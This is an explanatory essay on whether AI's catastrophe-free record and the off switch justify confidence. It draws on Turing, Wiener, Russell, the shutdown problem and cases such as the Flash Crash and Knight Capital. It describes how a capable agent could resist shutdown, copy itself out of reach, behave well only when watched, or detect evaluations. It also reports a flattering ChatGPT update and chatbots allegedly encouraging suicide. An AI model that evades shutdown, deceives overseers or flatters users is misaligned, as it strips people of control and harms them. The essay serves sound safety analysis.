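# Why past AI systems have not caused a catastrophe, and whether future ones can be switched off

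## The two claims: AI has caused no catastrophe, and it can be switched off

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines able to choose actions or answers to achieve aims that people give them. Businesses have used such machines for decades to plan routes, schedule transport and bid for advertising space. For almost as long, some scientists have warned that a much more capable machine might escape human control and cause serious harm, possibly even human extinction. People who doubt the warning often argue that AI systems have run for decades without causing a catastrophe, and that anyone can switch off a machine that misbehaves.

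The lack of an AI catastrophe so far is reassuring partly because people were able to stop past systems. Doubt about whether future systems can be switched off therefore also makes this record less reassuring.

### Optimisers, objectives and agents

An optimiser is a program that searches for, or learns, the actions that score best on some measure, called the objective. A car's route finder, whose objective is travel time, compares many possible routes and returns the quickest. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a "standard model" of AI in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. He writes that new ideas within this model have appeared fairly regularly since the 1950s. His examples of the results include satellite navigation, the planning of robot assembly, and Deep Blue, the chess program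 that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses a series of actions to pursue a goal. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner senses walls and furniture and chooses one movement after another until it has covered the floor. Russell's definition, "an entity that perceives and acts", is broad enough to include a thermostat. The worry that AI can't be switched off concerns agents that plan much further ahead than either of these devices.

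Some agents work out how to act by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. A program that bids for advertising space might receive a reward of 1 for every sale that follows an advert. It tries different bids, observes which ones lead to sales, and adjusts. Formally, the designer supplies a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system then learns a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each situation, so as to make the expected value of

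r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as it can, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a sale ten steps away is worth about a third of a sale now. Nothing in the formula refers to an off switch or to the wishes of the person holding it, unless the designer writes them into the reward.

A language-model agent is a newer kind of system built around a language model, a very large neural network trained on text to predict the next word. Ordinary software turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in as text, repeating this until the task is done. An agent asked to book a holiday might search for flights, compare prices, fill in the airline's form and send a confirmation.

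### The argument in four steps

Put together, the sceptic's two reasons make this argument:

1. Optimisers have run for decades, in a great many places.
2. None of them has caused a catastrophe.
3. When one misbehaved, people stopped it.
4. So people will be able to control future optimisers too, including far more capable ones.

Step 2 is hard to dispute if "catastrophe" means millions of deaths or human extinction, but it needs checking against actual accidents if the word also covers dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in losses. The argument is most often about the larger scale, and "catastrophe" has that meaning in the rest of this section.

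Step 2 does not require anyone to believe that optimisers are harmless. A catastrophe needs two things to happen, and the chance of it is a product:

chance of catastrophe = chance that a system starts on a disastrous course × chance that nobody stops it in time

A clean record shows that the chance of a system starting on a disastrous course, multiplied by the chance that people fail to stop it, has been small. It doesn't show which of the two chances made the product small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system in ten starts on such a course and people stop every one, so there are no catastrophes. There would also be none, or almost none, if systems almost never started on such a course. But in the first case safety depends entirely on people stopping these systems, and if they began to succeed only nine times in ten, one system in a hundred would end in catastrophe.

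According to step 3, the record is good because humans intervened, which is closer to the first case. Step 4 follows from step 3 only if the off switch keeps working as systems become more capable, and that premise is missing from the list.

A sceptic could object that the old optimisers were never dangerous, because they were too weak or too confined to do much damage. That may well be true of a route finder. But then the record is reassuring only about weak and confined systems, and step 4 is about other systems. Once systems are no longer too weak to do much damage, safety depends on being able to switch them off. The sceptic could also predict that engineers will give future systems better objectives, so that nobody needs to stop them. Perhaps they will, but the record in steps 1 to 3 is not evidence for that prediction.

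### Turing, Wiener and the power switch

The power switch was mentioned in one of the earliest public discussions of thinking machines. In May and June 1951, five British computing pioneers gave talks on BBC radio's Third Programme. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs the series from transcripts, as no sound recording survives. The physicist Douglas Hartree opened the series by assuring listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Ten days later, the mathematician Alan Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but denied that they must know what will follow from their orders, any more than a gardener needs to understand germination to plant a seed.

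Towards the end of the talk, in the typescript that Copeland printed in *The Essential Turing*, Turing raised the possibility of a machine that thinks more intelligently than people do. He said that even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", people would as a species "feel greatly humbled". He mentioned turning off the power only in passing, in a passage about human pride, and did not examine whether it would work. In another talk of the same year, which Russell quotes in his 2022 essay, Turing said more bluntly that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control".

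Computers then moved out of the laboratory quickly. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004). During this expansion, Norbert Wiener made a proper argument about the off switch in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued against a belief he had met among the general public that, because people make machines, a machine's operation must stay "at any time open to human interference".

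Wiener objected that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients have sound muscles but cannot stand, because their muscles send back no information about the body's position. People supervising a fast machine could likewise have full power to intervene but "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

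Wiener's plainest case, in the same article, is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. It fills his warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. The off switch works throughout, but he is bankrupt before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. Wiener's darkest example leaves no room for a late correction. A learning machine trained on war games controls the button in a nuclear war and wins "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival.

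The American computer scientist Arthur Samuel replied to Wiener within months. In *Science* in September 1960, he argued that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. This answers the fear that a machine will spontaneously rebel, but it does little against Wiener, whose bottle factory follows its owner's instructions exactly. By allowing for subsidiary intentions, Samuel also conceded more than he may have meant to, because the later case against the off switch depends on an intention derived in this way.

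Four years later, in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener blamed the character of the machines' owners rather than the speed of the machines. He said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". People who worshipped gadgets or disliked making decisions would hand the decisions over to machines. On this account, the owner of the bottle factory might see the bottles piling up and still leave the plant running.

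### Russell's list, and the stronger sceptics

Both claims appear in Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (October 2019), which collects objections he had read in articles or heard at conferences. One is the bare induction that, because there are "zero examples of machines killing millions of humans", it cannot happen in future. Russell listed it with the observation that pocket calculators never took over the world, among arguments that "hardly merit refutation", and did not refute it. He called the other claim, "we can always just switch it off", perhaps the most common response among AI researchers.

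Russell did reply to the claim that AI can be switched off. He argued that a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than people, would have foreseen the switch and taken steps against it. It wouldn't need a wish to stay alive, because being turned off would make it fail at whatever objective people had given it. In Samuel's terms, avoiding shutdown is a subsidiary intention. Russell compared expecting to simply flip the switch to expecting to beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, "just by putting stones on the right squares". Both are difficult because the opponent plans ahead. But Russell was describing a hypothetical machine, and he stated his conclusion as certain, although it depends on how a system represents its objective and how well it can plan.

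The simple argument that AI will cause no catastrophe because it has caused none so far is easy to rebut, and it appears mostly in the writings of its critics. Russell names nobody who holds it. The sceptics he does name have better arguments, which he quotes and rebuts. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusts the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with serious risks as they arise, which would explain why AI might continue to cause no catastrophe. Russell answers that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that when it does work, it consists of people pointing out how things could fail, which Pinker wants less of. This is a strong reply to complacency, but it does not show that a safety culture would fail with AI, and most of the world's reactors have not melted down. A more recent position, similar to Pinker's, is that AI is a "normal technology" that spreads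 slowly enough for ordinary safeguards to keep pace.

Other sceptics question whether a machine would have a motive to cause harm. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, held that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell agrees that nobody needs to build in such an instinct, but the two disagree about whether something with the same effect would appear anyway, as a means to other ends. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its assigned goals without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell accepts that the machine could understand this but denies that understanding would help, because if its objective leaves those troubles out, it has no reason to avoid them.

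### Three questions about the off switch

Wiener and Russell both doubted that people could rely on turning a machine off, but they doubted different things. Much of the argument about off switches goes wrong because people use "we can switch it off" to answer several questions at once.

An off switch here means any way for people to halt a system. Someone can unplug a kettle, or a bank can freeze a stolen card by withdrawing its access to the account. Stopping modern software is closer to freezing the card. A program on one computer can clearly be switched off, but this is less clear for a program that thousands of people have copied. No switch can remove the knowledge of how to build such machines. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that the fact that computers stand ready for use "cannot be turned off".

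To press the off switch in time, people have to notice that something is wrong and be willing to act on it. Wiener worried about the first in 1960 and the second in 1964. People are less willing to stop a system when it earns money or when stopping it would also do harm. Whether they would act in time is a question about people and their institutions, so we can learn a lot about it from the history of older machines.

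That history is much less help in judging whether a future system would let itself be switched off. Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, and no chess move could stop someone from cutting its power. The question arises only for an agent that can take actions that affect its own shutdown. Researchers use the term "shutdown problem" for the task of building an agent that is useful, stops when told to, and does not try to prevent anyone from telling it to stop. A robot lawnmower that never starts, for example, is easy to stop but useless. One that mows well and stops at the press of a button still fails if it has learned to avoid whoever is carrying the remote control. An agent is called corrigible if it tolerates or helps its operators' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Researchers have since tried to define this property with formal criteria. A corrigible agent is like a trainee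 who hands over a half-finished job when the supervisor asks for it, even while believing that the supervisor is wrong.

A system can be stopped only if the answer to all three questions is yes, so modest doubts about each add up. If each answer had a 95 per cent chance of being yes, given a yes to the ones before it, the chance of stopping the system would be about 86 per cent. A capable agent might also make a yes less likely for more than one question at a time. It could copy itself to computers its operators do not control, so that no single switch would stop it, and behave well whenever people were watching, so that nobody saw a reason to switch it off.

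## What harm past automated systems did, and what limited it

Whether automated systems have ever caused a catastrophe depends on how much harm counts as one. Under SB 53, a September 2025 California law on the most capable AI models, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model must also have taken more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and have done one of a few listed things, such as evading its developer's control. No system from 2010 or 2018 could meet these additional conditions, so only the casualty and dollar thresholds are useful for judging past harm.

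In this section, "catastrophe" means harm above either threshold. Ordinary software has caused harm on that scale. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software, acting on a faulty sensor's readings, repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software followed a fixed rule and did not optimise anything. The best-known accidents with trading programs, self-driving cars, recommendation systems and chatbots include deaths and a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars, but they fell below both thresholds, with one disputed exception in Myanmar.

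### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points but ended the day 348 points down, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a news summary of the official inquiry. The CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that supervise the futures and securities markets, published the inquiry as *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010).

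They traced the collapse to a program that one investment firm was using to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, valued the contracts at over $4 billion. He added that bad economic news from Europe had already made the markets nervous, and that sellers were struggling to find buyers. The program followed a simple rule, which WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes:

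contracts to sell now = 9% of the previous minute's trading volume

The rule took no account of price. Selling faster when volume rises makes sense if heavy trading means many people want to buy. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the program's contracts for about nine minutes and then sold them aggressively over the next three. After that they mostly traded contracts back and forth among themselves. These trades all counted as volume, so the program sold faster just as real buyers were disappearing. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., according to findings quoted in Mother Jones (2010). By then, investors trying to reduce their holdings had sold some 30,000 more contracts than investors trying to increase theirs had bought.

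At 2:45:28 Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised. In slides presented later that month, the CFTC and SEC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to this pause. Nobody had switched off the selling program, which kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause worked by giving buyers time to return, so nobody needed to know which program was at fault.

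The pause covered only the futures. Buyers also vanished for many individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices far from those of a few minutes earlier. Exchanges later cancelled those trades, but few other kinds of accident can be undone in this way. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee later judged that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short if major news broke. The selling program may not have been the only cause. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders.

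### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million through an order router called SMARS. This program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges, but did not decide what to trade. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

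SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped it once a customer's order was complete. Knight moved that counter to another part of the software in 2005 and did not check whether Power Peg would still stop. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the missed server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

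SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in other companies that it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the router at any time, but they took about 45 minutes to stop the orders because they did not understand what was happening. Starting around 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed them as alarms, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior staff then noticed a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not display the account's $2 million limit and raised no alarm. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router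 when it malfunctioned. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them.

This resembles Wiener's 1960 warning that the people supervising a fast machine might not know when to turn it off. Knight survived only because a group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with Getco, as Finextra reported.

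### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 miles per hour when Elaine Herzberg began to push her bicycle across the road. The car hit and killed her. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, sets out the sequence of events.

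The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going. It was not designed to predict that someone might cross the road away from a crosswalk. When the software calculated that a collision was imminent, a feature called action suppression delayed any planned braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this feature to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

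Uber relied on the human operator to intervene. She had a clear view of Herzberg throughout the 5.6 seconds, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

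Nobody stopped the car in time, but Uber took its whole test fleet off public roads the next day. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there. Testing resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two operators per car and a limit of 25 miles per hour. Uber had changed the software by then, and in its simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before impact. The fleet was easy to stop partly because nobody depended on it, as Uber had stopped carrying passengers in the test cars four months before the crash.

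### Social-media feeds

A social-media feed ranks posts by how likely each user is to click on, comment on or share them. The system learns from billions of such reactions and is one of the most widely used optimisers ever built. Russell claimed in the New York Times in 2019 that systems of this kind maximise clicks by manipulating people's preferences, with disastrous results for democracy. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, before soldiers killed thousands of them in 2017. If the algorithms contributed materially to those killings, the harm far exceeds 50 deaths, though it did not come from a single incident. No experiment can now establish how many people would have died without the algorithms.

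The effect of feed ranking on political opinion is easier to test. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested it with Facebook's owner, Meta, in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023). For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of one ranked by algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different posts, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not change measurably. This is good evidence against a large effect on individuals over a few months, but it doesn't rule out effects that build up over years or that arise when politicians and newspapers adapt to the ranking. Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the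 study, so the ranked feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the normal one.

A later experiment did find an effect. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. Within ten days, feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. So ranking can change attitudes, though the experiment does not show that X's usual ranking has made them much worse.

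Meta could change or remove its ranking whenever it liked. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* (2021) described internal proposals to stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of sharing. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, accepted the change for some political and health content but resisted extending it if it would noticeably reduce engagement. The 2023 experiment helps explain his resistance, because people with an unranked feed spent less time on the site, where Meta sells advertising.

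### Deaths and chatbots

Developers turn a language model into a chatbot by training it to give answers that people rate highly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that gave extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot became so flattering that it endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update about three days after fully releasing it, according to *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

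Some families say chatbots have contributed to deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her claim and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

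The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. That month, other users and families filed seven more lawsuits against the company, four of them over suicides. These are allegations, and a suicide rarely has a single cause. The private conversations went on for months before anyone outside them knew there was a problem. By contrast, when an update that made ChatGPT more flattering alarmed thousands of users at once, OpenAI withdrew it within days.

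| Case | What the software did | Harm | Time taken to stop it | Who or what stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Sold futures in proportion to recent trading | Dow down nearly 1,000 points, with most of the fall reversed that day | About 13 minutes from the start of the sale | The exchange's automatic pause |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Split up and sent customers' orders | Over $460 million | About 45 minutes | Knight's staff |
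| Uber test car, 2018 | Drove a car on public roads | One death | Too late for the car; one day for the fleet | Uber, then Arizona's governor |
| Social-media feeds | Ranked posts by predicted reactions | Disputed effects on politics; alleged role in mass violence | Still running | Nobody |
| Chatbots, 2024–2025 | Conversed with users | Deaths alleged in lawsuits | Three days for one update; over a year for the limits on minors | The companies |

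### What limited the harm, and whether it still does

The software did nothing to keep itself running in any of these cases. Knight's staff misread the fault and made it worse, but they still regained control because SMARS did nothing to hinder them. Six features of these older systems helped limit the harm, though not every system had all six. Language-model agents already lack some of these features.

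The older systems could take few actions. SMARS could send orders and the Uber car could steer, accelerate and brake, so an engineer could list every kind of harm that either might do. Knight's losses show that the harm can still be large, but its kind is limited. A faulty order router cannot also drain bank accounts or rewrite its own monitoring software. Agents built on language models can do much more. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser by clicking and typing as a person would, and agents that write software can usually run commands on a computer. Developers can limit an agent's actions by confining it to a sandbox, an isolated computer with restricted access to the outside, but this works only if the agent cannot get out. In July 2026 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

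SMARS also contained no representation of the people who ran it or of any means of stopping it. It processed orders, prices and completed trades. It did not receive the information that customers' orders were already complete, although another part of Knight's system had it. A program with no representation of shutdown can't plan to prevent it. This limit no longer applies to language models, which learn from text that describes computers, companies and off switches at length, and can pick up clues about who is watching. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Whether an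 agent has any reason to use such knowledge against its operators depends on its objective.

Most older optimisers worked on short tasks and then started afresh. A route finder keeps no plan from one journey to the next, and a chess program's plans end with the game. Social-media ranking is the exception, since it learns from users for years. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, provides the best-known measurements of how long a task language-model agents can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

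chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In the January figures, the horizon doubled about every 89 days after 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May that a stricter version, which requires 80 per cent success,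 was doubling every 4.2 months.

A 16-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours. The model may finish them much faster, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work unsupervised. A business that needs reliable work has to give it shorter tasks. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about an hour to about 15 minutes when METR required 80 per cent success. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Even so, agents can now complete some tasks that involve many steps and several changes of plan.

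The other half of this limit, that each job starts fresh, still partly holds. The computer scientist Arkoudas writes in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that a model's training has "a clear beginning and a sharp end". The model's parameters then stay fixed, so an agent does not normally learn from one job to the next as a social-media feed does. But it can save notes and files and read them later, and since April 2025 ChatGPT has also been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations.

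The systems' limited ability also helped, though more by making recovery possible than by preventing harm. SMARS had no intelligence and still lost a fortune, but it could not respond to what Knight's engineers did, so they could make mistakes and try again. METR's time horizons are the best general sign that this limit is weakening, because a system that can do a day's software work can presumably also remove an obstacle or find a way round it. The horizons do not measure how well a model performs against people who are trying to stop it, though a model that fails half its long tasks would probably make mistakes there too.

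Older systems also ran on machines that their owners could identify. Knight had eight SMARS servers, and Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe. This limit still holds for models that run only on computers belonging to their developers or a few cloud companies, and it's why OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update so quickly. It does not hold for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can keep and run a copy. Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. Many of those copies are surely idle or deleted, but Meta has no list of the ones still in use.

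Finally, most of the older systems were easy to replace or do without. Knight's customers could send their orders through another broker, and nobody depended on Uber's test cars. Meta's ranking, the one system in the table that nobody stopped, was expensive to give up. Companies are only beginning to depend on agents. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Only 37 per cent reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as the year before, so many of them could probably still stop using agents without much loss. Users can resist losing a system sooner than companies do. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many people protested that it restored the old one for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from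 ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Engineering, regulation and market feedback

A sceptic who shares Pinker's trust in a culture of safety could argue that careful engineering, regulation and the losses companies suffer from their mistakes have prevented a catastrophe so far, and will keep protecting people even if the six limits disappear.

There is good evidence for this. The Chicago exchange had installed its automatic pause before the Flash Crash. Uber changed its software and its staffing after one death. Knight's failure nearly bankrupted it, which gave other brokers good reason to take notice. Arkoudas adds that the United States already regulates critical software by industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees programs that control reactors, the Federal Aviation Administration those that fly aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration those in medical devices. He also argues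 that errors in conventional software have done far more damage than AI has. The 737 MAX crashes support his argument, but they also suggest that AI has a better record partly because, until recently, few people put it in charge of anything as dangerous as an airliner.

Russell, who takes the risks of AI seriously, also expects economic incentives to encourage strict standards early in AI's development, because a failure would damage the whole industry as well as the company responsible. He is less hopeful about enforcement, because someone with bad intentions could still deploy an unsafe system, just as criminals spread malicious software now.

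The cases show how patchy this protection was. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of automated trading. Most of it took effect in July 2011, a year before Knight's accident, and Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its systems kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm fixed that system but did not check whether others could send mistaken orders. In Uber's case, the NTSB found that federal guidance gave no way to evaluate an automated driving system.

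Aviation has far stricter rules, yet the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the 737 MAX. Its pilots had switches to cut off the motor that the software used to push the nose down. The crew of the second aircraft used them, but at high speed they could not correct the tail stabilizer's angle by hand. They turned the motor back on, and the software pushed the nose down again.

Market feedback helps limit harm when the company that causes the harm also pays for it, as Knight did. Meta earned money from the ranking that its critics wanted it to change, so it had a financial incentive to leave the system on.

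Engineering, regulation and market feedback clearly made many systems safer, but often after an accident. They had time to work because the system stayed stopped. Uber spent nine months changing its cars and procedures while the cars stayed off public roads. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and it did not carry passengers again in the United States for more than 21 months. Industry-by-industry regulation also suits a reactor or an aircraft better than a general-purpose agent, because the same model can trade shares and write hospital software. Arkoudas would reply that regulators should still judge each use separately, and for most uses that seems right. It is less clear which regulator would be responsible for an agent that departs from its assigned task.

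## How much a record without catastrophe can prove

A sceptic can find the record of older AI systems reassuring without knowing why those systems did so little harm, just as people trust a bridge that has stood for 70 years without knowing any engineering. Statistics can show how much trust a record without catastrophe justifies. In this section, "catastrophe" again means millions of deaths or human extinction.

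### A bound from zero events

Suppose that each of n trials has the same chance p of ending in catastrophe, and that no trial affects another. The chance of getting through all of them safely is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record a surprising piece of luck, so statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have given the record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value left satisfies

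(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, and n is large, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. For example, if none of 1,500 patients reacts badly to a new drug, doctors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one patient in 500 will.

For AI, the simplest trial is a year. If we count from the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that launched the field, n is 70 and p is about 4.2 per cent. If the yearly risk were that high, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 30 years would be 1 − 0.958³⁰, or about 72 per cent. Both percentages are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero. But someone who knew nothing about AI except its record could not rule out a yearly risk of 4 per cent.

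To get a best guess instead of a ceiling, we have to assume how likely different levels of risk were before considering the record. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. His rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of catastrophe in the coming year, or 1 in 72, and about a 30 per cent chance over the next 30 years. Few people would accept his starting point here, because it makes a yearly risk above 50 per cent as plausible as one below it. A lower starting estimate gives a lower answer, but then most of the reassurance comes from the estimate, not the record.

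A longer record gives a much tighter bound. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has survived to estimate the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened early humans much as they threaten people now, so the whole period is evidence about those risks, but only the last 80 years or so are evidence about nuclear weapons.

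### Which trials to count

A sceptic can object that 70 is far too small, because people have run optimisers an enormous number of times and each run could count as a trial. A billion trials without a catastrophe would put the ceiling on the risk at about three in a billion per run. That is the right calculation for someone about to run another route finder.

It is less help to society as a whole, because the number of future runs will also be enormous. At the ceiling, the chance of at least one catastrophe in m further trials is

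1 − 0.05^(m/n)

The ceiling on the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the ratio of future trials to past ones. If people run optimisers as many times in the next 30 years as they have so far, the ceiling is 95 per cent, whether that number is a thousand or a trillion.

Either way of counting assumes that future systems resemble past ones in whatever kept the past ones safe. In statistical terms, it treats them as members of one reference class, the group of cases from which one generalises. Suppose 10,000 people have walked across a frozen lake and the ice has held every time. The next walker has good reason to be confident, but those crossings don't show that the ice will hold a ten-tonne lorry, and another 10,000 crossings on foot wouldn't either.

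Likewise, a billion runs without a catastrophe are good evidence about route finders but poor evidence about agents that might recognise and resist attempts to stop them. The record for capable agents is short, since models with a time horizon of five hours, by METR's measure, appeared only in late 2025. For a one-year record (n = 1), the formula gives an upper limit of 95 per cent on the annual chance of catastrophe, which rules out almost nothing.

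Copies of one model are not independent trials, because they share the same parameters. A flaw that stays hidden in one copy may stay hidden in a million until the same circumstances expose it in all of them.

No formula can settle which reference class is right. People who count agents as ordinary software assume that whatever kept past systems safe still applies, which people who count them separately doubt. The choice depends on why the record is clean, so the sceptic can't rely on the record without explaining it.

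### What the record rules out

Bayes' rule is another way to weigh the record. It multiplies each explanation's starting probability, judged before considering the evidence, by the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true. It then rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent. The starting probabilities below are invented.

| Explanation | Before the record | Chance of 70 clean years | After the record |
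|---|---|---|---|
| People can control AI at any level of capability | 40% | 100% | Just under 50% |
| People can control AI only below a level that no system has reached | 40% | 100% | Just under 50% |
| AI is dangerous at any level, with a 5% chance of catastrophe each year | 20% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

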